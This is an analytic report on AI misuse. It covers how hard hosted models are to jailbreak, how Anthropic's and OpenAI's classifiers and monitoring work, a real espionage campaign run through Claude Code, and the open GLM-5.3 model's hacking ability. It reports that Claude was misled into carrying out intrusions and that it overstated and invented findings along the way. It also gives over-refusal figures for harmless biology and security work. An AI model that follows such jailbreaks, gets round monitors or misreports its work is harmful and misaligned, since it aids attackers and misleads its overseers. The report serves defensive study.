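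Filtering does not stop a developer who wants dangerous material in the training data. The seller of MessiahGPT, who claims to have trained a model on dark web archives, would have no reason to filter them. Filtering also would not stop for long the well-funded expert attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss.

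## Tests of how well hosted models resist jailbreaks

The leading hosted models still contain dangerous knowledge, so what a malicious user can get from one depends largely on how hard that model is to jailbreak. Published estimates range from ten minutes of an expert's time to no success in 1,700 hours. They differ because testers attacked different companies' models, asked for different kinds of help and set different standards for success.

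### A jailbreak that still worked after seven months

For their May 2025 paper on dark LLMs, Fire and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. It still worked on many leading models, including commercial ones. The researchers then developed a more general version, which got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tried. The jailbroken models would answer almost any question and produced examples of crimes in various fields, often with step-by-step instructions. The university's *Proceed with Caution* mentions theft, drugs, insider trading and hacking.

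The paper gives no success rates and does not list the models. Keeping the jailbreak secret was sensible, but success rates would have helped attackers little. Without these rates, a reader can't tell whether the jailbreak worked every time or once in twenty attempts, or how the companies compared. The paper also doesn't report checking whether the answers were correct. It is most useful as evidence about patching, because a jailbreak that anybody could read on Reddit had kept working on many models for months.

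Fire and colleagues reported their findings to several providers, directly and through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Several companies never replied, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their programmes. According to the university, most companies saw such problems as minor compared with privacy breaches and ordinary software bugs.

Ben-Gurion University's *Clear and Present Danger* reports that the same group later tested another range of commercial and publicly accessible models and found weaknesses in every one, but it gives no figures either. Lior Rokach, one of the two lead researchers, said awareness had grown over the past year and some companies now looked for weaknesses themselves, but their efforts still fell far short of what was needed. The group wants mandatory oversight and independent testing, as in other high-risk industries.

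### Which remedies reach which models

The 2025 paper proposes five remedies. It also notes that nobody can patch an open model once copies are in circulation, which limits what most of the remedies can do.

| Remedy | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping harmful material out of the training data | Works for models trained afterwards | Works for models trained afterwards, until someone trains the material back in |
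| Firewalls that check requests and answers | Cover every user at once | Work only if the person running the model switches them on |
| Unlearning | Possible at any time | Possible only before release, and fine-tuning can reverse it |
| Continuous red teaming (testing by simulated attack) | The provider can fix what testers find | Helps only before release or with the next version |
| Public awareness | Does not change the model | Does not change the model |

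Firewalls here are much the same as safeguard classifiers. The paper's examples are IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard.

Fire and colleagues hope that unlearning could one day remove dangerous abilities from models that developers have already released. That could work only for hosted models, because the provider can replace their weights. The paper also suggests restricting casual access, especially for children, but a provider can restrict access only to its own service.

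Firewalls and red teaming therefore protect hosted models far more than open ones. They are also the remedies with the best published measurements, many of which come from Anthropic.

### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks. The researchers focused on these because a novice trying to make a weapon would need correct answers to many different questions, and a trick that works on only one would be of little help.

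The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, permitted subjects included high-school chemistry and common medicines, while forbidden ones included how to obtain and purify restricted chemicals.

The researchers then had a language model write questions and answers on both kinds of subject. Because it had to write the forbidden answers, they used a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It would count as an uncensored model if Anthropic published its weights. The researchers created more examples by rewording the existing ones and adding known jailbreaks, had a model invent further attacks, and mixed in many harmless conversations. They then fine-tuned two language models on the resulting data.

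The first classifier checks the user's request. The second checks the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after each word fragment how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. For example, an answer about the sawing illusion could begin with the history and be cut off when it reached the box.

Because the rules are in plain language, the researchers can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new training examples, without retraining the main model.

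### What the first tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to attack an early version. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The best attempt got answers to six at a similar level of detail. One report at first looked like a complete success, but the classifier had correctly flagged the text, and a fault in the surrounding software then let a little of it through.

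Six detailed answers out of ten could still be useful to someone who already knew the rest. The early version also refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so the researchers trained a second version and tested it with automated attacks, including jailbreaks they had kept out of its training. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

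Combining the best figures from the two tests would be a mistake because they come from different versions. Thousands of hours of human attacks failed against the version that refused too many requests, while the low refusal rate comes from the version that the researchers tested automatically.

### Cheaper classifiers, and the jailbreaks that testers found

The same basic design did worse in later human tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks, each of which took a tester 27 hours on average to find. The testers now had eight questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal if it got all eight answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

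The second classifier's weakness was that it saw only the model's answer, and some answers look innocent without the question. Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the request and answer together, which worked better but used 50% more computing power. To reduce this, they had a small classifier check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones (about a tenth of the total) to a larger classifier.

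The final version reduces computation further by using a probe for the first check. A probe is a very simple classifier that uses the main model's internal activity as its input. The model has to compute this activity anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation.

| Design | Human testing | Universal jailbreaks found | Computing cost, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer (original) | 695,000 queries | 4, after 27 hours on average | 1 |
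| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 queries | 1, after 100 hours | 1.5 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty programme | About 0.3 |
| Probe first, then probe and larger classifier | More than 1,700 hours | None | About 0.04 |

If the original design added about as much to the cost of running a model as Sharma and colleagues had reported, the final design adds about 1%. The final design flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Lower costs matter for safety because they make a company more likely to check every conversation.

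The evidence that the later designs are harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers also counted partial jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 of these in the original design and two in the second, but they sent the second only a third as many queries. At the original rate they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

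Expert attackers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the design in the third row, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. If a bounty programme turns up nothing, that shows only that its participants didn't succeed.

A jailbreak can also make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of very hard science questions normally, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An open model usually loses little when someone removes its refusals, so a jailbroken model may not keep its full advantage over an open one. The researchers warn, however, that the loss varied widely and that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce performance less.

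### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from many companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. The best attackers can evidently avoid most of the loss that Anthropic measured.

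Jailbreaking had come to require much more effort, though. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first, because a publicly known jailbreak worked on it, and more than seven hours to break the second, which required a new one. The institute expects that a novice would need much longer.

That progress was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said it took five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

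More capable models were not much more resistant to attack in a public competition, where general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. This is encouraging because it means companies can make their models more resistant. But if a company puts its effort elsewhere, its models will be no harder to jailbreak as they become more capable, and a successful jailbreak will be more dangerous.

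A 2026 test suggests that strong defences have spread from biology to hacking, although one model is not enough to establish a trend. The institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, which is close to the earlier figures for biology and far longer than ten minutes. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

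Hours of expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Once software does much of the searching for jailbreaks, an attacker's budget may matter more than the hours an expert spends.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, reports what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking under the same conditions. Alongside the results, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that at least one developer already uses.

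Sellers of criminal chatbots seem to view the market similarly. The 2025 WormGPT variant ran on Grok, as did Kriminal.ai in August 2026. An operator who wants to sell a jailbreak only needs to defeat the safeguards of a model that is good enough for customers, not the best safeguards available.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, contains some of the most recent detailed results. OpenAI first switched off the external safeguards and tested the model's own refusals against a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models.

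| Type of request | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The gap overstates the progress because the attacks were chosen for their success against earlier models. Astra would presumably do worse against new attacks designed to defeat it. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI also reports improvement against attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns.

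Even at a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one hacking attack in twelve would get through, so the external safeguards still matter. Astra has detectors that read its internal activity, much like Anthropic's probes. These detectors can pause an answer while another system examines it. A quick classifier also looks for conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer.

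OpenAI used automated tools to attack the whole Astra system. Unlike ordinary users, these tools could see Astra's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards follow. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software, and OpenAI added defences against them. One part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had reported spending more than 700,000 hours looking for universal jailbreaks.

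Four outside companies also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the task well. The result doesn't mean that Astra has no jailbreaks, because OpenAI chose the companies, set the criteria, and had found jailbreaks itself. OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. Like Anthropic, it aims to make them take a lot of resources to find.

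### The cost to honest users

Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, the non-profit that helped OpenAI test gpt-oss, sent the safeguarded version of Astra harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol.

These figures are much worse than the 0.05% in Anthropic's study, mainly because they measure something different. Anthropic counted flags across all traffic, and most conversations have nothing to do with forbidden subjects. A virologist, who asks about closely related subjects every day, will be refused far more often than the average user.

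Security researchers sometimes have to write exploits to test a flaw, so hosted models refuse some of their requests deliberately as well as refusing others by mistake. The standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks of this kind, while a version for vetted defenders completed 92%. The safeguards removed nearly all of an ability that defenders need, and OpenAI relies on vetting to decide who gets it back. Stricter hosted models also make downloaded ones more attractive to researchers no company has vetted.

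### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

The published times measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but using someone else's may take minutes. Both of the easiest successes described above, the institute's ten-minute attack and the Ben-Gurion group's use of a Reddit post, depended on public knowledge. Fire and colleagues counted about 141,000 members in one Reddit community devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break are therefore a strong barrier only if the provider fixes the jailbreak before it spreads.

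A provider can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, and companies now seem to take fixing jailbreaks more seriously than they did in early 2025. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a defence and tests again, and that it has a team for urgent cases. It also checks new models against old jailbreaks, which should prevent a repeat of the Reddit case at OpenAI. But outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's claim that a fix works, and the one published attempt to check a fix, for GPT-5.5, failed for technical reasons.

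Bug bounties help only if companies accept jailbreaks as bugs. A software flaw often has a definite fix, but a defence against one jailbreak may not stop a slightly different one, so it is harder to tell when a company has solved the problem. In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre published work on how far the existing system for reporting software flaws could be adapted to AI safeguards.

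Searching for a jailbreak is also easy to notice. Anthropic's testers sent about 53,000 queries for each serious jailbreak they found in the original classifiers. A criminal who sent that many suspicious requests from one account would probably lose the account long before finding anything. Spreading the requests over many accounts is safer but costs more.

OpenAI first responds to a suspicious account with closer monitoring and stricter refusals, and can eventually ban it. Companies that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. The operator of a criminal wrapper has no reason to identify its customers honestly, but without honest identifiers it risks losing its entire account when OpenAI notices what its customers are doing.

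Breaking a hosted model takes experts effort, and attackers may have to repeat that effort after every fix. A person running an open model doesn't face these obstacles, since the model only has to be altered once, by one person.

### Holding a model back

A provider that doubts its safeguards can also keep a model from the public. OpenAI decided in September 2026 that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were sufficient, and it released the model widely. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

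In an essay at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

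The test results support this reasoning. More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker more help with each generation. If a company's models are improving faster than its safeguards, delaying a release gives it time to improve the safeguards. The pause may also have hurt Anthropic less than one would expect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though the company was also facing growing criticism from people who work on AI safety.

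If one company pauses, a malicious user can still turn to another company's model, and FAR.AI's results show how cheap that can be. A pause also can't hold back an ability forever, because the cost of building a model with that ability keeps falling. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile because they delay criminals' cheap access to new abilities. Defenders can use the same models during the delay to find and repair weaknesses. In December 2025, the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so defenders would have about that long to prepare, provided that no equally capable hosted model was easy to jailbreak.

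## A jailbroken commercial model in a real attack: the 2025 espionage campaign through Claude Code

Testers who jailbreak a hosted model usually stop once it gives them a forbidden answer. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group using a jailbroken Claude to break into real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002.

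The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which Claude can run commands and work through long tasks with little supervision. Claude's safety training should have made it refuse, but the attackers misrepresented their purpose and it complied. They targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins and said technology companies and government agencies were among the victims, but did not name them.

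### How much of the work Claude did

The attackers chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote programs to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People stepped in mainly to approve important steps, such as the start of a break-in or the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

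Anthropic gives two examples of this division of labour. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In the theft of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operators contributed only about 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples, so the overall estimate must count something besides time. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but published no formula. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes building the software that coordinated the attacks. The figure is best treated as a rough indication that Claude did most of the work under human supervision.

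Most of the hacking tools were standard, freely available programs for testing security, and the group's own software mainly connected them to Claude. The group was state-sponsored, so it presumably already had people who could use these tools. Claude helped by letting the group attack many organisations at once with very little staff time.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Wrong details from AI models also seem to have held back the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. But professional hackers can catch many such errors easily, for example by trying a password to see if it works.

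### What Anthropic could see and do

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, after sustained activity triggered its monitoring. Over the next ten days it determined the full extent of the attacks, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its account in November. Anthropic did not say when the campaign had begun, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers went unnoticed.

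Anthropic's records showed thousands of requests, at times several a second, far faster than a person could have sent them. Much more data went into Claude than came out as text. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files, since a model explaining things to a person would have written more.

The records also helped Anthropic identify the targets so it could warn them. The warnings may have done more good than the bans. Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had passed their access to victims' networks on to other teams, who could continue without Claude. Victims who knew about the break-in could lock those teams out.

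If the group had used a downloaded model, no provider could have given these warnings, and the victims would have had to notice the attacks themselves.

Providers also publish what they learn, so that other companies can recognise similar behaviour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. After the Claude Code campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began building a system to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

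### The complaint that nobody could check it

Many security researchers disliked Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said it contained no indicators of compromise and described ready-made techniques that existing defences could detect, according to CyberScoop. Indicators of compromise are traces of an attack, such as the address of an attacker's server, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the publication "90% Flex 10% Value".

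The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that government agencies routinely include the missing indicators when they expose state-sponsored hacking. Without them, an organisation that Anthropic had not contacted could not find out whether it was also a victim, and outsiders had no evidence with which to test the attribution to China.

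Others doubted the central claim. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported scepticism about how independently Claude had worked, and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that critics called the account "made up" or overstated.

Beaumont's point about ready-made techniques is consistent with Anthropic's account. Anthropic had also said that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools, and its claim was that an AI model had operated them. The complaint about evidence is stronger. A provider has good reasons to withhold the attackers' conversations, which could expose victims and teach other criminals, but it can usually publish the addresses of the attackers' servers without either risk.

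Anthropic later partly addressed this complaint. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes indicators of compromise for several newer cases. These help defenders look for those attackers, but they don't help anyone check the 80% to 90% estimate from 2025, because Anthropic still holds the records behind it.

Outside evidence supports the general pattern better than it supports the number. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The research group OALABS learned this from a copy of the hacker's working files, so the finding does not depend on claims by Anthropic or OpenAI.

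### Why the attackers accepted being watched

The group used Claude even though this let an American company record its targets and methods. Running a downloaded model would have kept them private. Anthropic does not discuss the group's reasons, but hosted models had two clear advantages over downloaded ones in 2025.

Commercial models were some months ahead of open models in capability. Even a small difference in reliability matters in a long attack, because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row without an error in about 36% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will do so in about 82%.

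Claude Code could also already run programs and carry out long tasks, so the group only had to connect it to hacking tools and coordinate the results. With a large open model, the group would have needed powerful hardware and probably more software of its own.

Being caught probably also did the group little harm. A banned attacker loses some accounts, and a state-sponsored group working from its own country has little reason to fear arrest. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had broken into several organisations.

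### Whether attackers still choose hosted models

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, found that state-backed and criminal groups were seeking large-scale, anonymous access to the best commercial models. They had automated ways of replacing banned accounts.

Anthropic's September publication covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. In it, the company concludes that the methods used in the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. The table lists four of the publication's cases.

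| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 | Stole email records from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Took data from an education company and a government agency, among others |
| One French-speaking political hacker | 42 | Got inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal operation | About 30 AI companies in one four-day campaign | Sought an unreleased Claude model but never reached it |

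The last case is strong evidence that some attackers still want the best model. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with the stronger Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says those two models' safeguards greatly reduce their usefulness to attackers. But Fable had been available only since June, and the results exclude any attackers Anthropic failed to detect.

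The attackers also made monitoring less effective by using stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a hosted model at the key owner's expense. The political hacker worked entirely on stolen keys for a month. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic can still see the requests, but they appear to come from a legitimate customer. Cancelling the key stops the attacker, but it may also interrupt the customer's business until they get a new one.

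Some malicious software depends on a hosted model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a program that spies on Android phones, sends Google's Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on what to tap. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google has disabled the assets connected with it. The makers built the program so that they could change its Gemini keys remotely, so a provider may have to cut it off more than once.

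The advantages of hosted models have shrunk. Anyone can now download software that coordinates AI models in an attack, much as GTG-1002's software did, and open models such as GLM-5.3 are far more capable than those of 2025. Earlier in 2026, Lawfare judged that open models could speed up the work of expert hackers but could not run whole campaigns on request, though that assessment may already be out of date.

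*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC attributed their low cost largely to freely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers can therefore run an open model themselves, or use a hosted one through somebody else's account, to avoid the scrutiny that GTG-1002 accepted. The NCSC does not say how many attackers use each method.

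Victims can do something about the first of these, although a provider cannot. Martin reports that the attack software creates a lot of conspicuous network activity, so it is easy to detect for now, and that it exploits familiar weaknesses. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. This protection works equally well whichever model the attacker uses.

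### What the public record misses

Most published cases of AI misuse involve hosted models, largely because providers can see what their users do. Nobody can monitor people who run downloaded models on their own machines in the same way.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, but almost nobody had engaged with them.

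The user's other documents described a much larger operation, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. OpenAI does not establish that either model was used in the campaign against Takaichi. It learned about this use of open models only because the user returned to ChatGPT for help editing the documents, and it would probably never have found out if the user had edited them with Qwen.

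Investigators who obtain an attacker's program may still be unable to tell which model helped write it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals were planning a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Their attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which helped convince Google that an AI model had helped write it. Google did not think the model was Gemini, but it did not identify another. If another company hosted the model, that company may have a record of its use, but if the criminals ran a downloaded model, the only record may be on their own computers.

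The record is uneven among hosted models as well, because a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. Outside researchers at ThreatDown exposed the criminal chatbot Kriminal.ai, which ran on Grok. A Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic used Claude, but Anthropic first learned of it from an outside group's tip. Anthropic also says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. Attackers often use several companies' models, as OpenAI found in 2025, so each provider may see only part of an operation.

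Evidence from attackers' own machines avoids some of this bias. The hacker whose files OALABS examined had used hosted models, which suggests that the preference for them is real and not just a result of who keeps records. But investigators mostly get such files from careless attackers, and careful ones may be more likely to run a model privately. Reports from victims cover both kinds of attacker, but they rarely show which model was involved.

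These gaps make trends hard to interpret. If Anthropic and OpenAI reported fewer hacking cases next year, it could be because their safeguards had discouraged attackers or because attackers had moved to downloaded models.

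## GLM-5.3: a highly capable open model with weak safeguards

An attacker who switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one usually loses some ability. For hacking, that loss shrank in late summer 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) published the weights of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. The model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack without human help. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks because it thought the model was dangerous.

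### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls before releasing the weights. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

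In a staged release like this one, a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it later. The early users can look for flaws in their own software and repair them before attackers get the model. The developer can also still decide not to publish the weights, a step it can't undo. But two weeks is not long enough to repair much. Even if a model finds a flaw in hours, somebody has to write and test a fix, and every user has to install it.

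According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The weights were public by early September, so anyone could then run their own copy without the screening and monitoring. People soon published altered copies with the refusals removed.

OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that their restriction is permanent, while Z.ai's was temporary. Anthropic can require applications for Mythos indefinitely because it has never published the weights, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the model.

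GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed copies and three fine-tuned versions. Few of those downloads can have ended up on home computers, because the model has 753 billion parameters and needs about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per weight. That is more than nine times the memory of the single chip that runs gpt-oss-120b. A criminal group would have to rent suitable machines or pay a service that already runs the model. Either arrangement leaves some record with the rental company or the service, but not with Z.ai.

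### Where the new ability came from

According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, which the company released on 16 June. All the improvement came from training after pretraining. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed "faster than we expected". But Axios reports that the company deliberately let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai was evidently trying to improve this ability and was surprised by how much it improved.

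The model card compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with two hosted American models. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws. In the other two tests, the model must build an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
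| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (building exploits within six hours) | 4.5% | 15.0% | 28.4% | 33.7% |

The claim that GLM-5.3 matches the leading American models depends on CyberGym, where even GLM-5.2 was only a few points behind. At building exploits, GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 but still well short of the hosted models. The gap may be larger than it looks, because Z.ai lists Fable 5 "with fallback", which presumably means Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests to an older model.

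These results also make GLM-5.2 look more dangerous in retrospect. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking to simulate an attacker, the model hardly improved, but Z.ai's further training of the GLM-5.2 base improved it a great deal. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for two months by then, so another organisation with enough data, computing power and skill could have trained it in the same direction. Few criminals could do that, but a state probably could. An evaluation of GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it would have missed this possibility.

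### Anthropic's tests

At the end of September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. The paper describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given it only to trusted defenders.

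GLM-5.3 built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai's model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

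Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and evidence that an unrestricted rival is dangerous helps justify its earlier decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own scores are a poor check on this bias because Z.ai also benefits when its model looks powerful. Evaluators with no model to sell are more useful.

### What other evaluators found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), allows a rough check on Anthropic's comparison. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. CAISI and Z.ai scored the test slightly differently, but their results for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart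 (21.4% and 24.4%). So GLM-5.3 probably comes close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding matches Z.ai's claim about the model.

An exploit is only one step in most attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular, an AI security research company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-step attacks. In each of 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents, the model had to choose a way into a simulated network, complete steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded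 for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts.

"At least once" is a lenient standard, and the model never completed the other ten scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. On this evidence, it is closer to the best hosted models at building a single exploit than at running a whole attack.

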